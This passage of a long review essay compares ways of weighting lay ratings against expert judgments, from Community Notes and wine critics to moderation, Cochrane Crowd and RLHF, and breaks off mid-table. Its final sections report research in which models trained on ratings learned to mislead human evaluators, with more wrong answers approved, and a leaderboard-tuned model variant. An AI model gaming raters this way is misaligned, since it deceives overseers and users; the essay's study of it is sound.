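The existing algorithm sets everyone's sensitivity to 1. Suppose one note's helpfulness is 0.4 higher than another's. After the model removes the effects of tendency and viewpoint, on average a rater with a sensitivity of 1 rates the better note 0.4 higher, a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 rates it 0.2 higher, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0 rates both the same. The model starts each person's sensitivity near 1, estimates it from their past ratings, and uses it as their weight when estimating a note's helpfulness.

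They tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. To check that sensitivity is a real trait, they split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The resulting weights did not differ greatly, with a median of 1.01 and 98% of raters between 0.48 and 1.45.

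The new method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings per note than the existing algorithm to reach the same accuracy. Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a note's score was to the score the same model gave it later, when the note had more ratings. They acknowledge that this test would not detect a model that quickly settles on a wrong answer.

The reported saving in ratings is also surprisingly large. Under ideal conditions, the paper's formula implies that equal weighting needs 1 + v times as many ratings as weighting by sensitivity, where v is the variance of the sensitivities when their average is 1. The fitted weights have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so v is about 0.04 and the expected saving is about 4%. The true sensitivities may vary more than the fitted ones, which the model is designed to keep close to 1. Even so, much of the reported saving probably comes from something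 other than better weights on the new ratings.

Simulated ratings provide a better test of accuracy because the researchers knew each note's true helpfulness. The new method's squared error was 6% lower than the existing algorithm's when every rater responded to quality, and 37% lower when half of them ignored it. The method can therefore recover true helpfulness if people rate roughly as the model assumes. Sensitivity weights also reduced the damage from simulated attacks. Such attacks are a concern because *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that bad raters could disable the existing algorithm if they made up 5 to 20% of all raters.

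Goyal and colleagues also argue that sensitivity measures more than conformity. If someone disagrees with the consensus for political reasons, they say, the viewpoint term accounts for the disagreement, so it doesn't lower that person's sensitivity. The correlation between sensitivity and the extremity of a rater's viewpoint was only −0.075. If an expert notices a flaw that most people miss, the expert's ratings will carry more weight once later raters agree.

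This is a good answer for left–right disagreements but a weaker one for others. If people who distrust health agencies consistently reject notes that both political sides accept, a model with one viewpoint number can't fully account for this and may treat them as insensitive to quality. Goyal and colleagues repeated their main tests with two viewpoint numbers and still saved about 24 to 27% of ratings, so the saving doesn't depend on using only one. But they don't report whose weights changed.

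An expert who correctly disagrees with the crowd loses influence unless the crowd eventually agrees. Sensitivity therefore measures a kind of conformity, but to a consensus that spans political sides, not simply to the majority.

### Critics and amateurs in matters of taste

No outside fact can show which rater of a wine or film is right, so Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, asked whose ratings best predict what another person will like. They compared 14 professional critics with 120 amateurs from the website Vivino on 1,978 Bordeaux wines, counting each vintage separately.

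The critics' ratings correlated with one another at 0.60 on average, and the amateurs' at 0.27. An amateur's ratings correlated better with a critic's (0.36) than with another amateur's. The researchers then used other people's ratings to predict which of two wines an amateur would prefer, giving more weight to people whose past ratings resembled that amateur's. Predictions based on critics were right over 3 percentage points more often than predictions based on amateurs. Predictions based on both groups were slightly more accurate still, provided each prediction used ratings from at least five people.

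Critics and amateurs may want much the same things from wine. If we treat the average correlations within each group as intraclass correlations, the opening section's correction for noise puts the correlation between the two groups' underlying tastes at 0.36 / √(0.60 × 0.27), or about 0.9. That would mean amateurs disagree mostly because their ratings are noisy or their individual tastes differ, not because they reject the critics' standards. But the critics did not taste blind, and the amateurs may have read the critics' scores, so the wines' reputations could explain part of the correlation.

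The result doesn't extend to every matter of taste. Analytis and colleagues cite a study of films in which a large database of amateurs predicted people's preferences slightly better than selected critics. They suggest that almost anyone can watch many films, while good wine is expensive, so amateurs get less practice. In their own data, critics had rated 53% of the wines on average and amateurs under 5%, which also made it easier to find a critic with similar tastes.

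Some amateurs still got better predictions from other amateurs. So a critic can be a reliable guide for one drinker and a poor one for another, and a recommendation system can weight the same critic differently for each of them. A platform that must show a note to everyone or to nobody can't vary raters' weights by reader.

### Weights as information and weights as votes

*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a website of the same name where volunteers compare pairs of videos and say which one recommendation algorithms should promote more widely. Every contributor can pull a video's overall score with the same maximum strength, a principle called "one contributor, one unit force". A median works similarly. If the median score is 50, someone who thinks a video deserves 60 gains no extra influence by saying 100.

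Tournesol's 2021 design lets each verified person vote, regardless of how accurate their past judgments were. It verifies people through email addresses from trusted organisations, such as universities and the World Health Organization, and plans to let existing contributors vouch for others. It asks contributors about their degrees and expertise, but under the unit-force principle a professor has no more influence than anyone else. Verification can still skew who votes. Hoang and colleagues concede that the email rule excludes most potential contributors, and those it admits are presumably better educated than average.

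Goyal and colleagues recognise the objection that unequal weights let somebody decide whose voice counts more. They reply that Community Notes gathers information rather than holding a vote, and that giving more weight to people with a better record is normal. In Tournesol's view, contributors are deciding what a shared system should do, so a person with unusual preferences has as strong a claim to influence as anyone else.

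Weighting by reliability suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asked, such as whether a source supports a claim or whether a photograph comes from an earlier war. Readers benefit from a correct answer, and giving less weight to raters who are usually wrong is unfair to nobody. Equal votes suit questions about what a group should want, such as which videos to promote, because giving less weight to unusual preferences discards part of what the vote was meant to measure. Bridging makes most sense when groups with lasting disagreements must live with the same decision, but it may leave many accurate notes on divisive subjects unpublished.

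When raters judge whether a note is helpful, they consider both whether it is accurate and whether the post needs it. A platform could ask about these separately. It could weight raters by reliability when asking whether the source supports the note, then use equal votes or bridging, which requires agreement among raters who usually disagree, to decide whether the post needs one. The platform would still have to decide which disagreements are about values. If it treats distrust of health agencies as a legitimate viewpoint, an accurate note about vaccines may need approval from people who reject the evidence behind it. Treating that distrust as error would reduce those people's influence even when an agency is wrong.

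## Using a few expert reviews to correct and direct the crowd

Reliability weighting and bridging both evaluate raters by comparing them with other raters, so a platform can't use either method to distinguish a well-informed dissenter from a mistaken one unless the rest of the crowd eventually agrees with the well-informed one. A small expert-labelled sample provides a standard from outside the crowd. A platform can use it to correct lay ratings of the other items, and use lay ratings to choose which items experts review.

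### Virtual moderation

*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes virtual moderation, a scheme for online discussions. A trusted moderator carefully judges a small number of comments. A machine learning model learns to predict those judgments from users' votes, then predicts what the moderator would have decided about every other comment. The forum shows or hides comments based on these predictions.

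In virtual moderation, votes serve only as evidence of the moderator's view. If forty people vote for a comment and ten vote against it, the forum may still hide it, because the ten may be people whose votes usually match the moderator's decisions. The Dawid–Skene model would treat a large group with a shared misconception as reliable raters, but virtual moderation would detect the misconception once the moderator had judged enough of the comments it affects. The drawback is that the moderator's own mistakes and preferences become the standard. The scheme also needs some users whose votes help predict the moderator's decisions.

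Wei Dai, who took part in the online discussion of the proposal, described a way to attack it. The attacker opens ten fake accounts (sockpuppets) and posts spam that the moderator is certain to hide. Five accounts always vote for the spam and the other five always vote against it. The model learns that this pattern of votes predicts removal. The attacker then uses the accounts to vote the same way on a stranger's good comment, and the forum hides it.

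Christiano replied that, with learning algorithms of this kind, the model is guaranteed to make only a few more mistakes on any fixed series of comments than if it had ignored the fake accounts from the start. If the pattern misleads the model and the moderator's decisions reveal this, the accounts lose influence and can regain it only by predicting correctly.

But the guarantee takes the comments as given, and this attacker also writes some of them. The attacker can post spam and have the fake accounts earn influence by correctly predicting its removal. Christiano accepted that this gives people a reason to post junk that is hard to detect, and called it a significant problem. He also argued that the worst case is no worse than before, because anyone who can post unlimited junk can already ruin a forum. His research on such attacks assumes some limit on the attacker, for instance that at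 least 10% of users are honest. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), which came out of that research, describes a reputation system with a strong guarantee of correctness under very pessimistic assumptions.

A more practical defence is to require a deposit for posting. *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (Dai, 2016) compares virtual moderation with an earlier proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in which people bet on what moderators would decide. Each commenter has to place the first bet, that the moderators would approve the comment. This bet works like a refundable deposit, so an attacker who needs a lot of spam to train the model would lose a lot of deposits. Christiano agreed that the deposit fixes the problem, and that betting alone might only reduce it. Another participant objected that a forum that demands deposits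 will get very few comments.

The discussion did not settle how many decisions the moderator would have to make. One participant thought that any workable system would need many more judgments from trusted people. Christiano saw no theoretical minimum, because the moderator needs to rule only when bettors who disagree about a comment have put up enough money to pay for the moderator's time. The prospect of a ruling keeps people honest in their other bets.

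### When one trusted rater is enough

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) shows that under strong assumptions a platform needs almost no trusted labels. The paper assumes that each item is either good or bad, that each rater has a fixed probability of being right, and that raters' errors are independent. The platform then needs to identify only one rater who is right more than half the time, without knowing exactly how accurate that rater is.

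Their algorithm counts, for each pair of items, how many raters treated the two alike and how many treated them differently. It then uses the signs of the leading eigenvector of the matrix of counts to divide the items into the two groups that best fit the ratings. The counts don't show which group is the good one, which is the sign ambiguity that affects all methods without an answer key. To resolve it, the algorithm chooses the group that the trusted rater's ratings mostly favor.

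The method works for the six raters in the opening section's table, on whom the Dawid–Skene procedure failed. The algorithm puts the two long answers in one group and the two short answers in the other. If we know that D is right more than half the time, we choose the labelling that matches D's ratings better, and all four verdicts are correct.

It works there only because length was the exact opposite of quality. If length had nothing to do with quality, the three raters who judge by length would still dominate the counts, so the algorithm would sort the answers by length. D would agree with that division about half the time, so knowing that D is good would not help. As in virtual moderation, the platform would need expert decisions on many items to discover that the crowd was judging by the wrong thing. The algorithm also tolerates fake accounts only if they make up a small fraction of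 raters.

Even when the assumptions hold, the method needs competent raters. Ghosh and colleagues define a rater's competence as (2p − 1)², the square of the skill measure used earlier, and the method's error is inversely proportional to the raters' average competence. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a competence of 0.64 and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.04, so the first contributes as much as sixteen of the second.

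### Correcting an average

If the aim is to estimate average quality, a random expert-labelled sample can correct the crowd without any assumption about how raters make mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for predictions from machine learning systems, building on an older technique from survey sampling called the difference estimator. It works equally well for lay scores:

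corrected average = average lay score on all items + average of (expert score − lay score) on the sample

The first term is off by the crowd's average error, and the second term estimates that error and removes it. If experts review a random sample, the expected result equals the average score they would have given all the items, however bad the lay scores are.

Suppose lay raters flag 14% of 10,000 posts. Experts review 200 of the posts at random, with these results:

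| | Experts find a violation | Experts find none |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters flagged the post | 15 | 11 |
| Lay raters passed it | 3 | 171 |

In the sample, lay raters flagged 26 posts (13%) and experts found 18 violations (9%), so the lay rate was 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 4 points from the 14% that lay raters flagged in the full set gives a corrected estimate of 10%. This is higher than the experts' 9% because the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of flagged posts than the full set.

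Correcting the crowd's ratings with the expert sample removes even a bias that all the lay raters share, but any bias that the experts share remains, because their judgments are the standard for the correction.

The simple correction can also make an estimate less precise, because poor lay scores add noise of their own. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much to rely on the lay scores:

estimate = expert average on the sample + λ × (lay average on all items − lay average on the sample)

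Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the crowd. When there are many more lay scores than expert labels, the best value is the covariance between lay and expert scores divided by the variance of the lay scores. In the example, λ is about 0.56 and the estimate is 9.6%. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the simple correction and 2.0 for the experts alone. Experts alone would have had to review about 350 posts instead of 200 to be that precise.

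*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that confidence intervals come out too narrow if researchers use the same data to train a predictor and to correct it. A platform that has used expert labels to decide which raters to trust should therefore use different labels for the correction, or divide the labels into parts and use each part to correct predictions trained on the others.

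### What each expert label is worth

The gain depends on r, the correlation between lay and expert scores. With the best λ and abundant lay scores, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times what it would be with expert labels alone. Variance is inversely proportional to sample size, so

value of one expert label = 1 / (1 − r²) ordinary expert labels

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule for planning studies: the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of about r². No unbiased method can do better when expert and crowd scores are both yes or no, but on finer scales a nonlinear correction sometimes can. The table applies the rule to correlations from earlier sections.

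| Lay scores | Criterion | r | Value of one expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon stars | Product tests | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| News crowd | One fact-checker | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| News crowd | Average of three fact-checkers | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Climate article crowds | Average of three scientists | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Climate article crowds | Average of three journalists | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Word similarity crowd | Published scores | 0.952 | 10.7 |

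The value of each expert review rises slowly at first and then steeply as the correlation increases. At a correlation of 0.9, each review is worth 5.3, about three times its value at 0.66. A crowd can therefore come within a few hundredths of a professional fact-checker and still not quite double the value of each review. This is partly because noise in the experts' own ratings lowers the correlation, even if the crowd knows the truth.

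At the rates Allen and colleagues paid, that crowd costs about $2 per article. If it rates ten other articles for every one that the three fact-checkers review, each review is worth 1.66 ordinary reviews, slightly less than the maximum because the supply of lay scores is limited. Rating all eleven articles costs $22 and saves 0.66 of a review, so at this ratio the crowd pays for itself if a review by the three fact-checkers costs more than about $33. If users had already supplied the ratings for free, as on many platforms, the crowd would be worth using whatever a review cost.

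*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested such savings in simulations with 15 to 200 expert labels from a pool of 1,000 items. For every type of data, the saving stayed below 1.25 times when r² was below about 0.2 and exceeded 1.25 times when r² was about 0.4. The paper recommends the higher figure, a correlation of about 0.63, as a target. The news crowd just reaches this target when measured against the average of three fact-checkers, while Amazon's stars are far below it.

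A platform also has to estimate the correlation r from expert labels. If 50 labels give a correlation of 0.66, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.79, so each expert label combined with the crowd's ratings could be worth anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7 expert labels alone. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces this uncertainty for AI judges by selecting which items people label. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. Compared with labelling a random subset, this cut the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7%, or gave the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer human labels. However, the estimate is no longer unbiased, and the method assumes that agreement between AI models predicts their agreement with people.

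These gains apply only to averages. In the moderation example, the correction shows that lay raters wrongly flagged at least 400 of the 10,000 posts if the true rate is 10%, but it doesn't identify which ones. A platform can use it to estimate how common violations are, or whether they have become more common since last year, but it offers almost no help to a moderator deciding whether to remove a particular post.

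### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows a limit on these savings when one AI model grades another, with a few correct labels to remove the judge's bias. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half, however many grades the judge provides.

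Suppose a model and a judge each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right. The judge grades the model by comparing their answers, so it misgrades the model on the ten questions the judge itself got wrong. In the best case, it catches all ten of the model's errors and marks ten correct answers as wrong. The correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones is then 0.67, which makes each correct label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model and judge remain equally accurate, this value approaches 2 as their accuracy nears 100%, but never exceeds it. For the same model, a judge that gets 98 questions right could make each label worth up to 5.4.

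The proof covers yes-or-no grades and the average score of a single model. A slightly weaker version holds when the judge can give intermediate grades. In experiments on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings above a factor of two, and only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

They note that the mathematics applies equally to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. The condition has to be adapted, because a crowd usually judges work without doing the task, and people can sometimes recognise a bad answer they couldn't have improved. In the example, the savings were limited because the judge misgraded answers at least as often as the model made errors. For a crowd that flags violations, the equivalent condition is that its wrong verdicts are at least as common as the violations.

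Moderation often meets this condition, because violations are rare. Suppose a crowd catches 80% of violations and passes 95% of harmless posts. If 5% of posts break the rules, the crowd is wrong on 5.75% of posts, and each expert label is worth 1.5 labels. If half of the posts break the rules, the same crowd is wrong on 12.5% of them, but each expert label is worth 2.4. The limit doesn't apply in the second case, even though the crowd agrees with the experts less often. It also doesn't apply to averages of expert scores on a fine scale, such as the word-similarity ratings. A human crowd's raw agreement with experts is therefore a poor guide to whether the limit applies.

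High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One model gets the same 80 right and five more, and another gets those 85 right and another five. The first model scores 95 against the judge's answers and the second scores 90, because each extra correct answer contradicts the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge will always rank better models lower if each model gets right everything the judge does. A crowd that marks answers by its own misconceptions could penalise experts in the same way. A random expert-labelled sample for each model removes this bias, but it requires paying for expert labels on every model.

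### Sending disputed items to experts

An expert has to look at individual items to decide them, so a system must choose which items to send. Many systems send experts the items on which raters disagree. Dai suggested this for moderation, with moderators reviewing the comments on which users' bets and the model's predictions differed most. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts which cases moderators would disagree about and sends only those to a panel. In one dataset, the panel had to review 60% of the cases before the results came close to those of a full panel review, so this approach can reduce the panel's work only modestly when disagreement is common.

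Disagreement is a useful signal when raters make independent mistakes, because a close vote is then more likely to be wrong. It doesn't help find errors that most raters share. In the earlier example, each rater is right 75% of the time on straightforward items but only 25% of the time on the misleading tenth. Suppose eleven such raters judge each of 1,000 items, and experts decide every item on which the raters split 7 to 4 or closer.

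| Items | Wrong by majority vote | Sent to experts | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 straightforward | 31 | 257 | 1 |
| 100 misleading | 97 | 29 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 128 | 286 | 72 |

Having experts review 286 disputed items corrects about 55 errors, compared with about 36 for 286 items chosen at random. But under this rule experts are no more likely to review a misleading item than a straightforward one, because the votes are equally lopsided in both groups. The crowd was confident about almost all the items that remain wrong.

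The platform can find these errors only by having experts check some of the items on which the crowd agreed. About 10% of the 714 accepted verdicts are wrong, so reviewing 100 at random would turn up about ten errors. That would be enough to reveal a serious problem, and the errors might share a feature that experts could look for in other items.

These random checks are also needed to correct the overall average, because the crowd's errors on disputed items differ from its errors on the rest. If experts review every disputed item and 100 of the 714 others, each of the 100 has to count about seven times in the average.

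Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, apply a similar correction to each item's vote. They train a program to imitate each crowd worker, ask real workers only about items where the imitated answers are uncertain, and use the real answers to correct bias in the imitated ones. In several data sets, an average of 0.1 new labels per item gave nearly the same accuracy as asking every worker about every item. But their method estimates how the whole crowd would have voted, so it reproduces any mistake the whole crowd would have made.

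### Cochrane Crowd

The largest success of this division of labour is probably Cochrane Crowd, a website run by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's reviewers need to find every randomised trial of a treatment, but databases add new papers faster than specialists can screen them. Volunteers complete a short training module, then read each paper's title and abstract and decide whether it describes a randomised trial. If enough volunteers agree, the site accepts their verdict, and otherwise an expert decides.

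*An evaluation of Cochrane's Crowd found that crowdsourcing produced accurate results in identifying randomized trials* (Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) compared the crowd's decisions on three screening tasks with conventional screening by two people. The crowd identified 97.7% to 99.7% of the trials and correctly rejected about 99% of the other records. Experts had to settle 16.6% to 19.7% of the records. By the time of the study, nearly 19,000 people had processed over a million records and found 178,437 reports of trials.

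The task suits a trained crowd because the abstract of a randomised trial usually includes a statement that patients were assigned at random. Volunteers don't have to decide whether the trial was well designed or its conclusions sound, which would require the kind of knowledge that lay raters of surgery lacked. The high sensitivity is also direct evidence that confident shared errors were rare on this task. A platform can't assume they are rare on another task unless experts screen a sample of the accepted records.

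### Improving the instructions and choosing the raters

An expert can affect thousands of items by improving an instruction, rather than settling a single item. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used disagreement to find gaps in a codebook, a written set of labels and rules for classifying what tutors and students said in tutoring sessions. Two experts had written a first version quickly and then spent six months revising it in weekly meetings.

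The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six AI models use it to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all six models choose the same label, 0.39 if they split evenly between two labels, and 1 if they all choose different ones. Experts then gave one of three kinds of help with the disputed cases, and an AI model used that help to revise the codebook.

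| Codebook | Accuracy of AI labels |
|---|---|
| Revised by experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions about the disputes (best version) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels of disputed cases, with reasons | 64.9% |

The better codebooks took only a few more hours of expert effort. The comparison should, if anything, have favored the experts' own codebook, because He and colleagues measured accuracy against labels that the experts had agreed on during the same six months. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without correct labels made it worse than the first version, so the experts' contribution mattered.

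The study doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing disputed cases, because the two approaches also differed in how experts gave their input and who wrote the final text. A codebook written by an AI model may suit AI models better. Even with the best version, more than a third of the labels were wrong, so it might be good enough for studying broad patterns in tutoring but not for judging an individual tutor.

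Experts can also spend their time choosing and guiding raters. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tried this at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference (*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, 2021). They asked 134 junior researchers, most of them graduate students, to write a trial review of a paper, then invited the 52 who did best to review for the conference and guided them through the process. The senior researchers who oversaw the reviewing said that about 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded their expectations, compared with 14% of reviews from the regular pool.

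The novices knew far more about machine learning than the public does, so the experiment is evidence about inexperienced specialists, not lay raters. It did not test selection and guidance separately, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The senior researchers judged the quality of the reviews, not whether the reviewers had reached the right verdict on the papers. But one trial review per candidate was apparently enough to find people who wrote better reviews than the conference's usual reviewers, and a conference can keep using those people for years.

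## Lay judgments of AI answers, and what happens when models are trained on them

Expert reviews can correct lay ratings of existing items. But AI developers also use ratings to train models, which changes what the models write in the future. The fifth premise is that a model trained on lay ratings improves by experts' standards as well as the raters'.

### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes in three stages. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

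Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, r_A − r_B. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices. Since the reward model computes a score from an answer's text, it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

In the last stage, the developer adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use the scores, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

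### Votes in public model comparisons

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that collects preferences of this kind from the public. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared visitors' votes with the judgments of two experts. *VisionArena* (2024) made a similar comparison for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) made one for computer programs, which users could run before voting.

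| Comparison | Users agree with experts | Experts agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, leaving out ties | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

Users agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with one another, except in the comparison with Llama 2. *Chatbot Arena* attributes the shortfall mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The result for programs is the best of the four, but it is weak evidence about lay raters because people who ask a model for code can often program.

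Crowd workers and experts can rank models in the same order even when they disagree on many individual comparisons. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between six models' answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In another 14.4% of these cases, one pair chose a winner and the other called a tie. The two groups' votes still put the six models in the same order. Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing the order.

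Experts also reverse one another, which makes the 9.2% less alarming. In a second collection, a benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items. Jha rightly warns that a stable ranking doesn't make the individual labels safe for training a reward model. But a reward model averages over thousands of comparisons, so scattered disagreements do limited harm. Consistent differences between lay and expert preferences are more serious, because the reward model can learn them.

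### Medical advice and emotional support

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had GPT-3 also answer them. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Ninety-six lay people then each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

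| Source of answer | Called valid | Trust, out of 5 | Would follow the advice, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, though none of the differences was significant. But the doctors' answers were a weak benchmark. Participants found them harder to understand, and six physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI answers as a whole. The low-accuracy group also included answers that physicians had marked only "maybe". So the study is stronger evidence that lay people seldom reject doubtful medical answers than that they prefer them to good ones.

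GPT-3 is old, but lay raters may be no better at telling newer models apart. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three models, including ChatGPT-5, to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the lay ratings were favourable and nearly the same for all three. However, the two groups rated different qualities, with physicians rating accuracy, completeness and possible harm, and lay people rating trustworthiness, usefulness and ease of understanding.

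The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so training on lay ratings of clarity could make such answers less accurate. For Gemini, though, lay people tended to trust the more accurate answers more. Both patterns are uncertain because there were only ten lay raters.

In emotional support, an answer can feel helpful while reinforcing a one-sided view of a quarrel. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It distinguished comforting the writer from endorsing the writer's account, for instance by agreeing that a friend had acted cruelly. The model answered each post in its default manner, as a friend, and as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people then looked for specific behaviours in the replies.

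A majority vote of the lay raters, about three per reply, caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The same vote caught 86% of the comforting behaviours. Across nearly 9,000 replies, the model endorsed users' accounts more often when acting as a friend than as a therapist, but lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A developer would thus get almost no warning from helpfulness ratings if a model began to endorse users' accounts more often.

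The trained raters also found endorsement difficult, with a kappa of only 0.40. Endorsing someone's account of a friend's cruelty may be the right response if the account is true. The study shows that lay raters often miss the behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour harmed anyone.

### Fiction

Trained and general readers can differ in a consistent direction when they judge literary style, even though style is partly a matter of taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked several AI models and 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The AI passages came either from models given only instructions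 and examples or from ChatGPT fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The paper's headline figures for quality with instructions only are odds ratios of 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for general readers. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ordinary odds and makes the preferences look stronger than they were. The percentages in the table allow for this.

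General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (kappa 0.08, compared with 0.41 for trained readers). Each reader's choice was therefore close to random, but on average general readers still preferred the AI. A larger crowd would only have made that preference more certain.

In a companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon examined the reasons readers gave. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. A reward model trained on the lay choices would probably favor smooth prose, including the clichés that put experts off. Fine-tuning on the authors' books used no ratings, and both groups preferred the resulting passages to the human-written ones.

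### Why optimization makes shared errors matter more

A model trained on ratings moves towards whatever the raters reward, unlike a recording of an operation, which stays the same even if raters like smooth movements.

Suppose an answer's rating is its true quality plus its appeal, meaning anything else that raters like, such as a confident tone. Quality and appeal are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Ratings then correlate with quality at 0.71, slightly higher than the correlation between Allen and colleagues' news crowd and fact-checkers. Because appeal averages zero, the average rating across all answers equals their average quality.

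If a model writes 16 answers and the one with the highest rating is kept, that answer's rating is on average 2.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 points above. The other 1.25 points are appeal, so the rating overstates the improvement by a factor of two. Choosing directly by quality would have gained 1.77 points.

More raters don't help, because they all respond to the same appeal. In general, when quality and appeal are independent and follow bell curves,

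gain in quality / gain in rating = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of appeal)

Quality makes up a smaller share of the gain in rating when a model can easily vary its tone but can't find a better answer. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, it accounts for only 8% of the gain. Quality can even fall if more appealing answers tend to be worse. If appeal has a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of −0.8 with quality, each point gained in rating lowers quality by a third of a point.

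Developers have reason to choose models that win votes on Arena, because its rankings attract attention. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customized "to optimize for human preference". He also quotes the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias from choosing the best score vanishes quickly as new votes arrive. That is true when a variant scored well by luck, but one that won through its appeal to voters will keep winning.

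### More convincing without being more correct

The best-known experiment on this problem used tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to this task and the other on general Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing two simple tests, similar to how their evaluators checked code.

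People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
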